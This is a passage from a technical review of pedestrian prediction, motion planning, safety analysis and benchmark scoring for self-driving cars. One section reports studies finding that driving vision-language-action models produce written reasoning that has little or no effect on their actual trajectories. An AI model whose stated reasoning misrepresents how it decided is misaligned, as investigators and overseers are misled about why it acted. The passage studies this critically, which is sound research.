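Removing any one input lowers the score by a few points, and keeping only the position lowers it by 14 to 21. The behaviour figures are probably optimistic, because the gaze and gesture labels came from human annotators. A car would have to detect gaze and gestures itself and would sometimes get them wrong.

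Body pose is less useful than one might expect when it is combined only with other motion data. Li and Müller's predictor reached 63% on the behaviour subset using pose, position and the car's speed. It identified every pedestrian who crossed, but with a precision of 63%, so it predicted "cross" for everyone or nearly everyone. Images and depth alone gave 66%, and all the inputs together gave 70%.

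The effect of gaze is small but seems real. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), a virtual-reality study with automated shuttles, adding eye gaze reduced the error in the final predicted position by about 4%. The gain was largest, 5.4%, at an approach angle of 45 degrees and smallest, 2.7%, at 90 degrees. Adding situational context also reduced the error, and the gain from using both was nearly the sum of the two separate gains. In *EgoTraj*, scene context reduced the average error from 0.19 to 0.16, and gaze reduced it further to 0.15. Both studies measured gaze directly, but a car 30 m from a pedestrian can at best estimate which way the head is turned, because with the camera assumed in the last section the head is about seven pixels wide and an eye about one.

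Adding more types of input does not always improve predictions. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) found that combining every pair of input types did worse than selecting the useful combinations, and attributes this to noise. Extra inputs can also make a predictor more sensitive to missing frames. In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hid some of the 15 frames in each PIE sequence. As the number of scattered hidden frames rose from one to five, an older model using images, pose, position and speed fell from 83% to 70%, while a newer one using only position and speed fell from 89% to 85%. Liu and colleagues' own model, which reconstructs the missing movement before predicting, fell from 91% to 90%.

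That is an impressive result for short gaps. Liu and colleagues also tested runs of consecutive hidden frames, but they hid at most five of the 15 frames in either test. A parked van often hides a pedestrian for the whole half second before she appears, leaving no visible frames from which to reconstruct her movement.

Vision-language models could help with unusual scenes, because they have learned from far more than driving data. Luo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 to label each pedestrian as about to jaywalk, cross, turn, stop or continue along the pavement. They gave these labels, along with labels for vehicles and the scene, to an existing trajectory predictor. Its average error fell by 2% overall and by 8% in the tenth of scenes where the original predictor did worst. These figures cover all road users, so they don't show how much the labels help with jaywalkers. Vision-language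 models are slow, but part of the benefit remained when the labels were two seconds old.

Asking a language model for the forecast itself has worked less well. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a dataset paper since updated with newer models, tested several language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on still frames. All of them did poorly at identifying which way the pedestrian was walking. Those two models have since been superseded, and still frames show movement poorly. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the video instead, and *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) adds changes in the car's speed to the prompt.

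### Should a car predict intent at all?

Some of these inputs, especially gaze, are useful mainly as clues to what a pedestrian intends to do. A sceptic could object that nobody can reliably judge people's intent by observing them, so a car should predict only motion, which it can measure.

Drivers often disagree about whether a pedestrian intends to cross. Jing and colleagues asked 74 licensed drivers to watch recorded encounters and mark, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car. Between 9 and 24 drivers judged each encounter. In more than 30% of the encounters, there was a moment when fewer than half of them agreed on any one answer. Models do no better, and the best one that Jing and colleagues trained agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

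The same data shows that intent is often clear. In more than 58% of the encounters, average disagreement stayed below 20%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from pedestrians who were undecided, which is useful information for driving. When Jing and colleagues used the disagreement to give ambiguous cases less weight in training, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.7%.

Predicting motion alone works less well for a person standing at the kerb, who has no motion to extrapolate. Rasouli and Kotseruba's best crossing model scored 0.93 for walking pedestrians and 0.82 for standing ones. They also trained one model to predict both intent and action. It got both right for 63% of the samples, only the action for 23%, and only the intent for 11%, where a system that ignored intent would have discarded the correct prediction.

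The two kinds of mistake about intent have very different consequences. Suppose 70% of the people at a kerb want to cross. Of those, 7% step out in front of the car, compared with 0.3% of the others. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.003 ≈ 0.05

which is the figure for the woman at the kerb. If the predictor decides that she wants to cross, her probability rises from 5% to 7%, so even when that is wrong the car is only slightly more cautious than it would have been without any estimate of intent. If it decides that she does not, the probability falls to 0.3%, and when that is wrong the figure should have been 7%, more than 20 times as high.

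The objection is right about one use of intent. A car should not assume that a pedestrian will stay out of the road because they seem uninterested in crossing. They might still step into the lane to look for a bus. A predictor can avoid this mistake by treating intent as a probability and setting a minimum for the chance that anyone near the road steps out. Signs that someone wants to cross can then raise the estimate, but signs of the opposite cannot lower it below that minimum. As a result, the car will sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

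The usefulness of predicting a pedestrian's intent depends on how far away she is. At 25 mph, a car that responds within half a second of her first step can stop in time if she is more than 14.5 m ahead, so it can rely on her motion alone. If she is closer, the car needs either an earlier clue that she will step out or a lower speed, which works even when the clue is wrong.

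## Following an error through the planner and ranking the risks

A wrong forecast does no harm until the planner acts on it, and planners use forecasts in different ways. The woman at the kerb in the earlier example is standing 1.5 m from the strip of road that an approaching car will drive over. The car is travelling at 25 mph and would pass her in 3 s. The predictor gives her a 5% chance of stepping out during those 3 s, at 1.4 m/s, with every moment equally likely.

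She needs T = 1.5/1.4 = 1.07 s to reach that strip. In that time a car at a steady speed v covers vT, and it needs vt + v²/(2a) to stop. If the stopping distance is no longer than vT, the front of the car cannot hit her. Whenever she sets off, the car is either far enough away to stop or so close that it passes before she arrives. The highest speed at which this works is

v = 2a(T − t)

With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 8.0 m/s (18 mph) or less can always either stop in time or pass before the pedestrian reaches its path. At 25 mph, there is a 0.23 s window in which, if she took her first step and then stopped in the lane, the car would hit her. If she has a 5% chance of stepping out, spread evenly over 3 s, the chance of a collision is 0.05 × 0.23/3, or about 0.4%.

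### What planners do with a 5% chance

A planner that minimises expected cost multiplies the cost of each possible outcome, including delay, by its probability and adds the results. Slowing to 18 mph for 20 m adds 0.7 s to the trip and removes the 0.4% chance of a collision. Slowing is worthwhile if the developers treat a collision as worse than about three minutes of delay, which any defensible weighting would do.

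Other planners set a limit on the probability of a collision and choose the highest speed that stays within it. A limit of 1 in 500 gives 22 mph. That limit is far too lax for a real car, and tightening it towards zero brings the speed down to 18 mph. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) applies the limit at each time step, so a limit of 0.1% could allow a collision probability of up to 3% over a plan of 30 steps. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) limits the probability over the whole plan instead, but notes that the guarantee holds only for the probabilities that the predictor estimated.

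A worst-case planner ignores probabilities and avoids every place the pedestrian could physically reach. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses such reachable areas for road users the car cannot see. If the woman could run at 2.5 m/s, she would reach the car's path in 0.6 s, and the car could safely go only 3 mph. At 3 m/s she would get there in 0.5 s, which equals the car's delay, so no speed would be safe.

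A contingency planner prepares one plan for each predicted future, and all the plans begin with the same few seconds of driving. *CogDrive* (2025), for example, keeps a short emergency trajectory that is safe in all the predicted futures. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) also calculates how long the car can postpone its choice. In our example, the car can hold 25 mph until it is 24 m from the woman, then slow gently, at 2 m/s², to 18 mph. If it is 40 m away now, it has nearly 1.5 s to see whether she turns away. If she does, it need not slow down.

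The next table shows the speed each planner would choose with the correct forecast and with two wrong ones.

| Planner's rule | Forecast: 5% | Forecast: 0.5% | "Steps out" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most likely future | 25 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Minimise expected cost | 18 mph | 18 mph | 25 mph |
| Keep collisions below 1 in 500 | 22 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Contingency plan | 25 mph, then 18 mph | 25 mph, then 18 mph | 25 mph |
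| Avoid the worst-case area | 3 mph | 3 mph | 3 mph |

A probability ten times too low changes the speed under only one of these rules, but a missing mode changes it under three. Giving "steps out" a small minimum probability would keep the expected-cost and contingency planners at 18 mph. The table also helps trace errors. If correcting the forecast leaves the planned speed at 25 mph, the planner's rule needs attention too.

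### The speed beside a parked van

When a van hides the pedestrian, the predictor has no track to work from, so the planner has to assume that someone might be there. If a person could appear at a distance s and stop in the lane, the car must be able to stop within s. Setting vt + v²/(2a) equal to s and solving for v gives

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at

With the same braking as before, the limit is 22 mph for someone 12 m ahead and 12 mph for someone 5 m ahead. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula but assumes a 1 s reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s², which lowers the limits to 17 and 9 mph.

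The limit falls as the car approaches the van, until the car is so close that it would pass before anyone could reach its path. The limit therefore depends heavily on the sideways gap between car and van. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the earlier formula v = 2a(T − t) gives 4 mph with a gap of 1 m and 23 mph with a gap of 2 m. These figures are slightly cautious, because a sensor on the car's front corner can see behind the van a little before the front of the car gets there.

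The usual objection to such rules is that they slow traffic too much. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three parked motorhomes with a gap of 0.325 m on a 30 km/h road. Following the rules' speed limit raised the journey time from 16.8 s to 29.1 s, and the car briefly slowed below walking pace at each motorhome. With extreme assumptions, such as ice and a sprinting pedestrian, the journey took 76.0 s. The driver-assistance company Mobileye had already called that kind of assumption "too defensive", since it would hold a car below 1 m/s even 5 m away from parked cars.

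Mobileye is right about the sprinter. But Graubohm and colleagues point out that Mobileye's test for blame is also demanding. To avoid blame, the car's average speed from the moment the pedestrian appears until impact must be lower than the pedestrian's, which may require the car to pass the parked vehicle at less than 10 km/h.

Cars crawl mostly in narrow gaps, because with more room they can move over by a metre and barely slow down. In a narrow gap, a car can reserve the lowest speeds for where and when people are likely to emerge, such as the school street in Santa Monica at drop-off time. That leaves some risk at other places and times, and Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone how much is acceptable.

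Better planning also recovers some of the lost time. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that plans for the likely case that the hidden area is empty, while keeping a safe response in case it is not. The planner was tested in simulation, on the assumption that the car detects everything in its line of sight. In another simulation, from *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars. A car whose planner allowed for hidden people detected the pedestrian at 6.5 m and stopped. A car whose planner did not was still at its initial speed when it detected the pedestrian at 5 m, and it swerved past with 0.3 m to spare.

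### False alarms and late braking

A car that brakes hard whenever someone seems about to step out will mostly brake unnecessarily. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out dangerously, and the software recognises 99% of those who do but also raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 of the others. For every million pedestrians, the car brakes correctly for 99 and needlessly for about 1,000. Waiting for more evidence would remove many of the false alarms, but at 25 mph the car travels another 1.1 m for every extra tenth of a second it waits.

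Needless braking can injure people too. If a car brakes at 7 m/s² from 25 mph, and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 s to respond and then brakes equally hard, the driver hits the car at about 20 mph. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden braking by robotaxis from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. The agency counted four crashes and three injuries, and closed the case after a recall.

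Uber dealt with false alarms by suppressing hard braking for a second, but that used up the time when braking could have helped. Matching the braking to the probability of a hazard is safer. Braking gently at 2 m/s² for half a second slows a car from 25 to 23 mph and shortens its stopping distance from 14.5 to 12.5 m. If nobody steps out, the passengers lose only a fraction of a second, and the driver behind can respond much more easily than to hard braking.

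### Emergency braking as a second layer

Many cars have a separate system that brakes when a collision is imminent. It can wait for stronger evidence than the planner can, so it should raise fewer false alarms, but it acts later and may only soften the impact. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires new cars to avoid contact with pedestrians in its tests, and also addresses false activation. The deadline for compliance is September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a government freeze have left it unclear whether the rule will take effect, and in what form.

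Self-driving cars can have a similar layer. Zoox (2026) describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the main system's planned trajectory is safe. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) describes a driver-assistance system for Mercedes-Benz that runs a conventional safety stack alongside an end-to-end network. Waymo checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

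A second layer helps only when it can succeed where the main system fails. If it uses the main perception system's list of objects, it will also miss any pedestrian missing from that list. Waymo says the network that generates its trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so at least part of that check may depend on the main system. Separate perception software avoids this problem, but fog can still impair the sensors that both layers use, and a van can hide a child from both.

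Errors in calibration, the measurement of where each sensor sits and points, are harder to notice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that they can shift the positions of objects while every sensor appears to be working. A developer can collect recordings in which the main system missed a pedestrian and count how often the second layer missed the same person.

### Three rows of a failure table

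Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table with one row for each way a part can fail. Engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for how often it occurs (O), and for how hard it is to detect before it does harm (D), then multiply the three scores. The scores below are invented to show the method.

| Failure | Triggering condition | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
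| Perception loses track of a person lying beside the car | Car stopped or barely moving; person very close to it | Car moves off and may run the person over | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Predictor omits "steps out" | Pedestrian standing still, away from a crosswalk | Car holds 25 mph until her first step | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Planner holds 25 mph beside a van | Narrow gap; no pedestrian in view | Car hits someone emerging 12 m ahead at about 13 mph | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |

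The first row describes a real failure. In a recall report published by NHTSA, Zoox said its cars might, in rare cases, resume driving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside them. By 21 May 2025 it had updated the software on all its cars on public roads.

The products are a poor way to rank these failures. The predictor's omission ranks first, but if another engineer scored its detection at 4 instead of 6, its product would fall to 128, below that of the person lying beside the car. The scores are also only ranks, so a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a 5. It makes more sense to deal with the potentially fatal failures first, whatever their product, and to replace scores with measurements where possible. For the van case, the stopping-distance formula gives an impact speed, and recorded drives show how often the car passes a van with a narrow gap.

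### A fault tree and its weak point

An FMEA treats failures one at a time, while a fault tree shows how they combine. The tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Here is a small one, again with invented probabilities.

- The car hits a pedestrian who steps out. This requires all of the following:
  - A pedestrian steps out close ahead (once per 10,000 miles).
  - The main system fails to brake in time (1%). Any one of these is enough:
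    - Perception detects her too late (0.2%).
    - Prediction gives the wrong path (0.7%).
    - The planner responds wrongly to a correct forecast (0.1%).
  - Emergency braking also fails (1%).

The small probabilities roughly add up when any one cause is enough for a collision. If a collision requires all the causes, their probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. That gives 1/10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one collision per 100 million miles.

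Now suppose that 1% of these encounters happen in fog, where each layer fails half the time, and that in clear air each fails 0.5% of the time. Averaged over all weather, each layer still fails 1% of the time. But the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0025

That is 25 times the 0.0001 in the simple calculation, so the car would hit someone once per 4 million miles. Fog makes both layers more likely to fail, though neither failure causes the other. An analyst can correct the tree by giving fog its own branch, but only after identifying it as a shared cause.

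*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on subsystems having approximately independent errors to justify a target of one serious error per billion hours. If three subsystems vote and their errors are independent, each can fail about once in 55,000 hours and the majority will be wrong only about once in a billion. The paper argues that bad weather makes cameras miss objects but makes lidar report objects that aren't there, so the two rarely make the same mistake. That may often be true, but fog also weakens the laser pulses that return from a real pedestrian. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that developers can't simply assume that neural networks fail independently, even when the networks use different sources of data, though its results don't directly cover combining camera, lidar and radar.

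An analyst can also give the planner separate failure rates for timely and late detection. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) does this in a simulation and finds that joint failures of perception and planning are less common than planning failures after a correct detection. That result depends on the model's low assumed rate of perception failure.

### What STPA and ISO 21448 add

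A fault tree contains only the causes that its author thought of. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to look for them. It treats the car as a control loop and asks how each command could be unsafe. For the brake command there are four possibilities:

- The car does not brake when it should.
- It brakes when it should not, as Zoox's cars did before the rear-end collisions.
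- It brakes too late, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco.
- It brakes for too short a time. Cruise's car stopped, then pulled forward with the woman underneath.

For each possibility, the analyst looks for causes, including combinations in which every part does what its designers intended. Causes can also lie outside the car, and *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to data collection, training and verification. In its example, a motorway system, unsafe actions include leaving difficult merges out of the training scenes. A similar omission for pedestrians would be leaving out people who are lying down. Kou and colleagues rate STPA well above FMEA and fault trees at finding hazards that involve no broken part, but also as slower and more expensive. Those ratings are the judgement of researchers who were proposing a version of STPA. Because STPA gives no probabilities,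 teams still need something like a fault tree to rank what it finds.

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, sets out what to do with the findings. A developer identifies insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, sets criteria for acceptable risk, and changes the design where necessary (ISO, 2022). The developer then evaluates the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios and, separately, from unknown ones, and keeps monitoring the cars in service. Evaluating unknown scenarios separately is the most useful addition, because a completed FMEA provides little information about failures that nobody listed. A revision of the standard reached the working-draft stage in July (ISO, 2026).

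### When prediction and planning are one network

An end-to-end network may have no separate forecast to correct, so the tree's branches for perception, prediction and planning merge into a single branch, "the network fails to brake". The analyst can still estimate how often that happens in fog, at night or beside parked vans. They can also list unsafe brake commands and measure how many failures the second layer catches, but they will find it harder to work out why the network failed.

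Some recent driving networks write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory, for example "stop to yield to the pedestrian", but this text is an unreliable record of why they chose that trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models by rewriting their reasoning and measuring how much the trajectory changed. Changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the trajectory at most 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did. The trajectory from NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 went to the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss, while AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202.

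*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had no measurable influence on its trajectory, although in tests by Manalu and colleagues this model was the most consistently sensitive to the reasoning's meaning. The two studies differ on whether the influence is small or absent, but in either case an investigator should not treat a sentence about a pedestrian in the reasoning as evidence that the car braked for her. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, also warn that reasoning can improve a model's driving without reflecting how it made the decision. Their training method made the reasoning 4% to 18% more faithful than two alternatives did.

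Changing the input gives better evidence. Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had given as its reason, erased it from the camera images, and ran the model again. An analyst could erase a pedestrian in the same way. If the planned braking stays the same, the car was braking for something else.

Researchers can also look for a forecast inside the network. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from a network's internal activity. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the vehicle about to be hit became strong only in the last second, too late for a car travelling at 25 mph to stop.

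Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal forecasts of three networks, and the plan they read out changed in 113 of 181 cases. This is close to the counterfactual test used on the San Francisco crash. But the alteration corrected a wrong forecast in only 34 of the cases and introduced a false conflict in the rest. The experiments also covered vehicles, which move more predictably than people on foot, and the altered plans were never used to drive a car.

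*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) tests another approach on three end-to-end planners, mapping which parts of the camera images influenced each plan and checking whether the maps can warn of a risky one. Such a map might show that the network had ignored a visible pedestrian, but it could not reveal a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

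## Scoring pedestrian predictors on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of recordings with known outcomes and an agreed way to score forecasts against those outcomes. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, so most published claims about predictors are based on them. The tests are open-loop, meaning that the recorded pedestrians do the same thing whatever the predictor forecasts, and no car acts on the forecast.

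### The main datasets and the standard test

Researchers score most crossing predictors on JAAD and PIE. JAAD has 346 clips from North America and Europe in varied weather. PIE has six hours of continuous video, but as Landry and Akhloufi point out, all of it comes from Toronto in clear weather. Gesnouin and colleagues give the number of pedestrians in each:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Cross | Share |
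|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, behaviour subset | 648 | 402 | 62% |
| JAAD-all | 2,580 | 490 | 19% |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 28% |

PSI, for which drivers judged pedestrians' intent frame by frame, is better suited to scoring intent than crossing.

Most researchers follow a 2021 protocol in which the predictor sees 16 frames of video and forecasts, one to two seconds ahead, whether the pedestrian will cross. A probability of at least 0.5 counts as "cross". Researchers train and test the predictor on separate parts of the same dataset. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) reports that some older papers also scored predictions on PIE frames from long before the crossing, when pedestrians seldom change what they are doing. The scores in those older papers are not comparable with the rest.

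Trajectory datasets are much larger. *MotionLM* (2023) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as 103,000 scenes of 20 s each, cut into 1.1 million shorter windows. For each window, the predictor must output six eight-second trajectories, each with a likelihood. Argoverse 2 is another widely used trajectory dataset. Both include vehicles as well as pedestrians, but Waymo's benchmark reports results for pedestrians separately.

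### Scores for crossing predictions

Let TP be the number of pedestrians correctly predicted to cross, FP the number wrongly predicted to cross, FN the number wrongly predicted not to cross, and TN the number correctly predicted not to cross.

- Accuracy is (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all forecasts that were right.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of "cross" forecasts that were right.
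- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of crossing pedestrians that the predictor found.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of the two is low.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses gets a higher probability than one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5.

A program that always answers "not crossing" is right for 81% of the pedestrians in JAAD-all and 72% of those in PIE, but its recall is zero. In the behaviour subset of JAAD, where most people cross, always answering "crossing" gives an accuracy of 62% and an F1 of 0.77. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* compares its predictor, ADAPT, with eleven older ones on that subset, and six of the eleven are no more accurate than always answering "crossing".

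The F1 score, often recommended for unbalanced data, depends on which answer counts as positive. In the same paper's PIE comparison, two older predictors, MTMGN and Dual-STGAT, have F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.91 against ADAPT's 0.83, although both are less accurate than ADAPT. Dual-STGAT has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.90. Its accuracy would be about 95% if those figures referred to the 28% of people who cross, and about 87% if they referred to the 72% who do not. The table gives 86%. MTMGN's figures fit the same pattern, so both F1 scores seem to measure how well the predictor identifies people who do not cross. A predictor that always answered "not crossing" would score 0.84 on that measure, slightly more than ADAPT scores for identifying people who cross.

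AUC avoids this problem and, as Yao and colleagues note, is less sensitive to the balance of the classes. But it doesn't show how many false alarms a car would face. Precision does, though only for the dataset's own mix of people who cross and people who don't. A predictor with a precision of 86% and a recall of 88% on PIE raises a false alarm for about 5.5% of the people who don't cross. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, but 1,000 pedestrians who each have a 5% chance of stepping out, it would on average correctly flag 44 of the 50 who do and wrongly flag 52 of the other 950. Its precision would fall to 46%.

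### The best scores in late 2026

Those PIE figures are for TrajFusionNet+, which Landry and Akhloufi published in September 2026. The table compares it with PedFormer (2023), ADAPT (July 2026) and *STC-MGNet* (October 2026).

| Predictor | PIE accuracy | PIE F1 | PIE recall | JAAD-all accuracy | JAAD-all F1 | JAAD-all recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not crossing" | 72% | 0 | 0% | 81% | 0 | 0% |
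| PedFormer | 93% | 0.87 | 85% | 93% | 0.54 | 46% |
| ADAPT | 92% | 0.83 | 81% | 91% | 0.76 | 78% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 93% | 0.87 | 88% | 89% | 0.73 | 82% |
| STC-MGNet | 88% | – | – | 87% | – | – |

PedFormer has the highest accuracy on JAAD-all but misses more than half of the people who cross. TrajFusionNet+ is four points less accurate but finds 82% of them. About a third of its "cross" forecasts on JAAD-all are wrong, but anyone choosing between the two for a car would pick TrajFusionNet+, provided the planner could handle the false alarms.

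Accuracy on PIE has barely changed since 2023, and most of the remaining differences between predictors are too small to interpret. PIE's standard test set has 719 pedestrians. If each counts as one independent case, an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about two points either way from chance alone. The margin for recall is about four or five points, because only about 200 of those pedestrians cross. Testing several overlapping clips of each pedestrian adds little independent evidence.

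Comparison tables also give different accuracies for the same predictor. SF-GRU, from 2020, has an accuracy of 76% on JAAD-all in the ADAPT paper and 84% in Landry and Akhloufi's. That difference is larger than the one between any two trained predictors in the table above.

### Scores for trajectories

Trajectory benchmarks measure distance. If x_t is the pedestrian's true position at time step t, x̂_t the predicted one and T the last step, the average and final displacement errors are

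ADE = (1/T) Σ |x_t − x̂_t|

FDE = |x_T − x̂_T|

When the predictor outputs k trajectories (six is standard), the usual scores are minADE_k and minFDE_k, the errors of the trajectory closest to the truth. Miss rate is the share of cases in which all k trajectories fall outside a tolerance. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's dataset, sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and both depend on speed and on how far ahead the forecast is.

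A pedestrian at the kerb has several plausible futures, so best-of-k scores rightly do not penalise a predictor for including the ones that did not happen. But these scores ignore the probability the predictor assigned to each future. Suppose a woman steps out at 1.4 m/s and keeps walking for 3 s, and any trajectory labelled "steps out" matches her path exactly.

| Forecast | Error of the most likely trajectory (ADE) | Best-of-six error (minADE₆) | Log loss |
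|---|---|---|---|
| "Waits" only | 2.1 m | 2.1 m | Infinite |
| "Steps out" has a probability of 0.01% | 2.1 m | 0 m | 9.2 |
| "Steps out" has a probability of 5% | 2.1 m | 0 m | 3.0 |

The second and third forecasts get the same perfect best-of-six score, although a planner would in effect ignore the probability in the second and could slow down for the one in the third. Log loss, the same cross-entropy that crossing predictors are trained to reduce, distinguishes the two forecasts. Mean average precision (mAP), one of Waymo's main scores, partly distinguishes them because it depends on the predictor's confidence. It also averages over types of movement, so the most common type doesn't dominate.

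Averaging over ordinary pedestrians can also hide the dangerous case. If one woman in 20 steps out in this way and the prediction is that all 20 will wait, the average error is only 0.1 m. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, report that less than 15 cm separated the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, and 8 cm separated the top 20 on Waymo's. Displacement error also ignores where the mistake lies. Placing someone a metre too far along the pavement adds the same error as placing someone on the pavement who is already a metre into the lane.

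### Testing on other datasets and at night

When Gesnouin and colleagues tested predictors on unfamiliar datasets in 2022, the predictors' accuracy and ranking both changed. After the researchers averaged the forecasts of networks trained on each dataset, a general image network that used only the last frame had the best AUC on JAAD-all, 0.76. PCPA, a specialised predictor that also used body pose and movement, scored 0.64.

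Landry and Akhloufi repeated part of this test with newer predictors. They trained each predictor on PIE and JAAD-all together, then scored it on each dataset separately. This test is milder because the predictor was trained on both datasets, but TrajFusionNet+ still did worse. They also had to remove the car's speed from the inputs because JAAD has no numerical speeds. A separate experiment measures the effect of removing speed alone.

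| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE F1 | PIE recall | JAAD-all F1 | JAAD-all recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one dataset | 0.87 | 88% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Same, without speed | 0.81 | 76% | 0.71 | 84% |
| Trained on both, without speed | 0.77 | 74% | 0.65 | 62% |

On PIE, most of the drop comes from losing the speed. On JAAD-all, it comes mainly from the joint training, which cut recall by 22 points. Accuracy on JAAD-all stayed within a point of 89%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. An older predictor did much worse. It classified everyone in JAAD-all as crossing, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 20%.

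Neither dataset is much use for testing night-time prediction, because PIE has no night-time clips and JAAD has three. For *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) collected night-time dashcam video from six cities and labelled 244 pedestrians. They showed two-second clips of 115 of these pedestrians to five people and two general-purpose AI models.

| | Accuracy | Crossing pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|
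| Five people, average | 88% | 86% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 21 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 17 of 32 |
| Always "not crossing" | 72% | 0 of 32 |

Gemini was less accurate than the constant answer. ChatGPT scored 79% on 115 clips, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 86%, and even its lead over the constant answer is uncertain. Newer versions have replaced both models. Neither was built for this task, and Takken and You did not test a specialised crossing predictor.

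It is also hard to tell from the results how much darkness matters, because nobody tested the same people and models on comparable daytime clips. Everyone misjudged one pedestrian in Madrid, who set off when a traffic light changed, but the light was not visible in the clip. The human score is not comparable with the 93% on PIE either, because NightSteps clips run up to the moment of crossing, while PIE clips stop a second or more before it. One person assigned all the labels, and the test leaves out some of the hardest cases, because Takken and You kept footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible and used a detector to find them, which excluded anyone the detector missed.

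### Does a lower prediction error mean better driving?

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to two planners in a simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and scored the driving on safety, speed and comfort. How well the car drove correlated strongly with the predictor's error during the simulated drives, but had no significant correlation with its average error on recorded data.

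The difference arises because a forecast changes what the car does, and other road users respond to the car. If a predictor makes the car hesitate at a crossing, pedestrians will walk in front of it when they would have waited for a car that pressed on. Recorded data contains only the responses to the original driver. Tran and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for 70% to 77% of the mismatch between error on the dataset and driving performance.

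Computing time also affected the results. When the simulation ran in real time, assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity gave better driving (0.75 out of 1) than any of the neural networks (0.65 at most), because the planner could make many more calculations in the same time. When the simulation was slowed thirtyfold, the best network did slightly better than constant velocity. Faster hardware would narrow the real-time gap today, but accuracy tables still leave out the time a prediction takes, which reduces the distance left for braking.

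Bouzidi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 50 interactive scenes from real driving logs, some of them pedestrian crossings. They compared a planner that used only the most likely trajectory with a contingency planner. This table shows the number of scenes with a collision for some of the predictors.

| Predictor | Best-of-six error on familiar datasets | Collisions, single-trajectory planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
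|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 7 | 3 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 8 | 1 |
| Simple extrapolation | 2.2 m or more | 9 | 2 |

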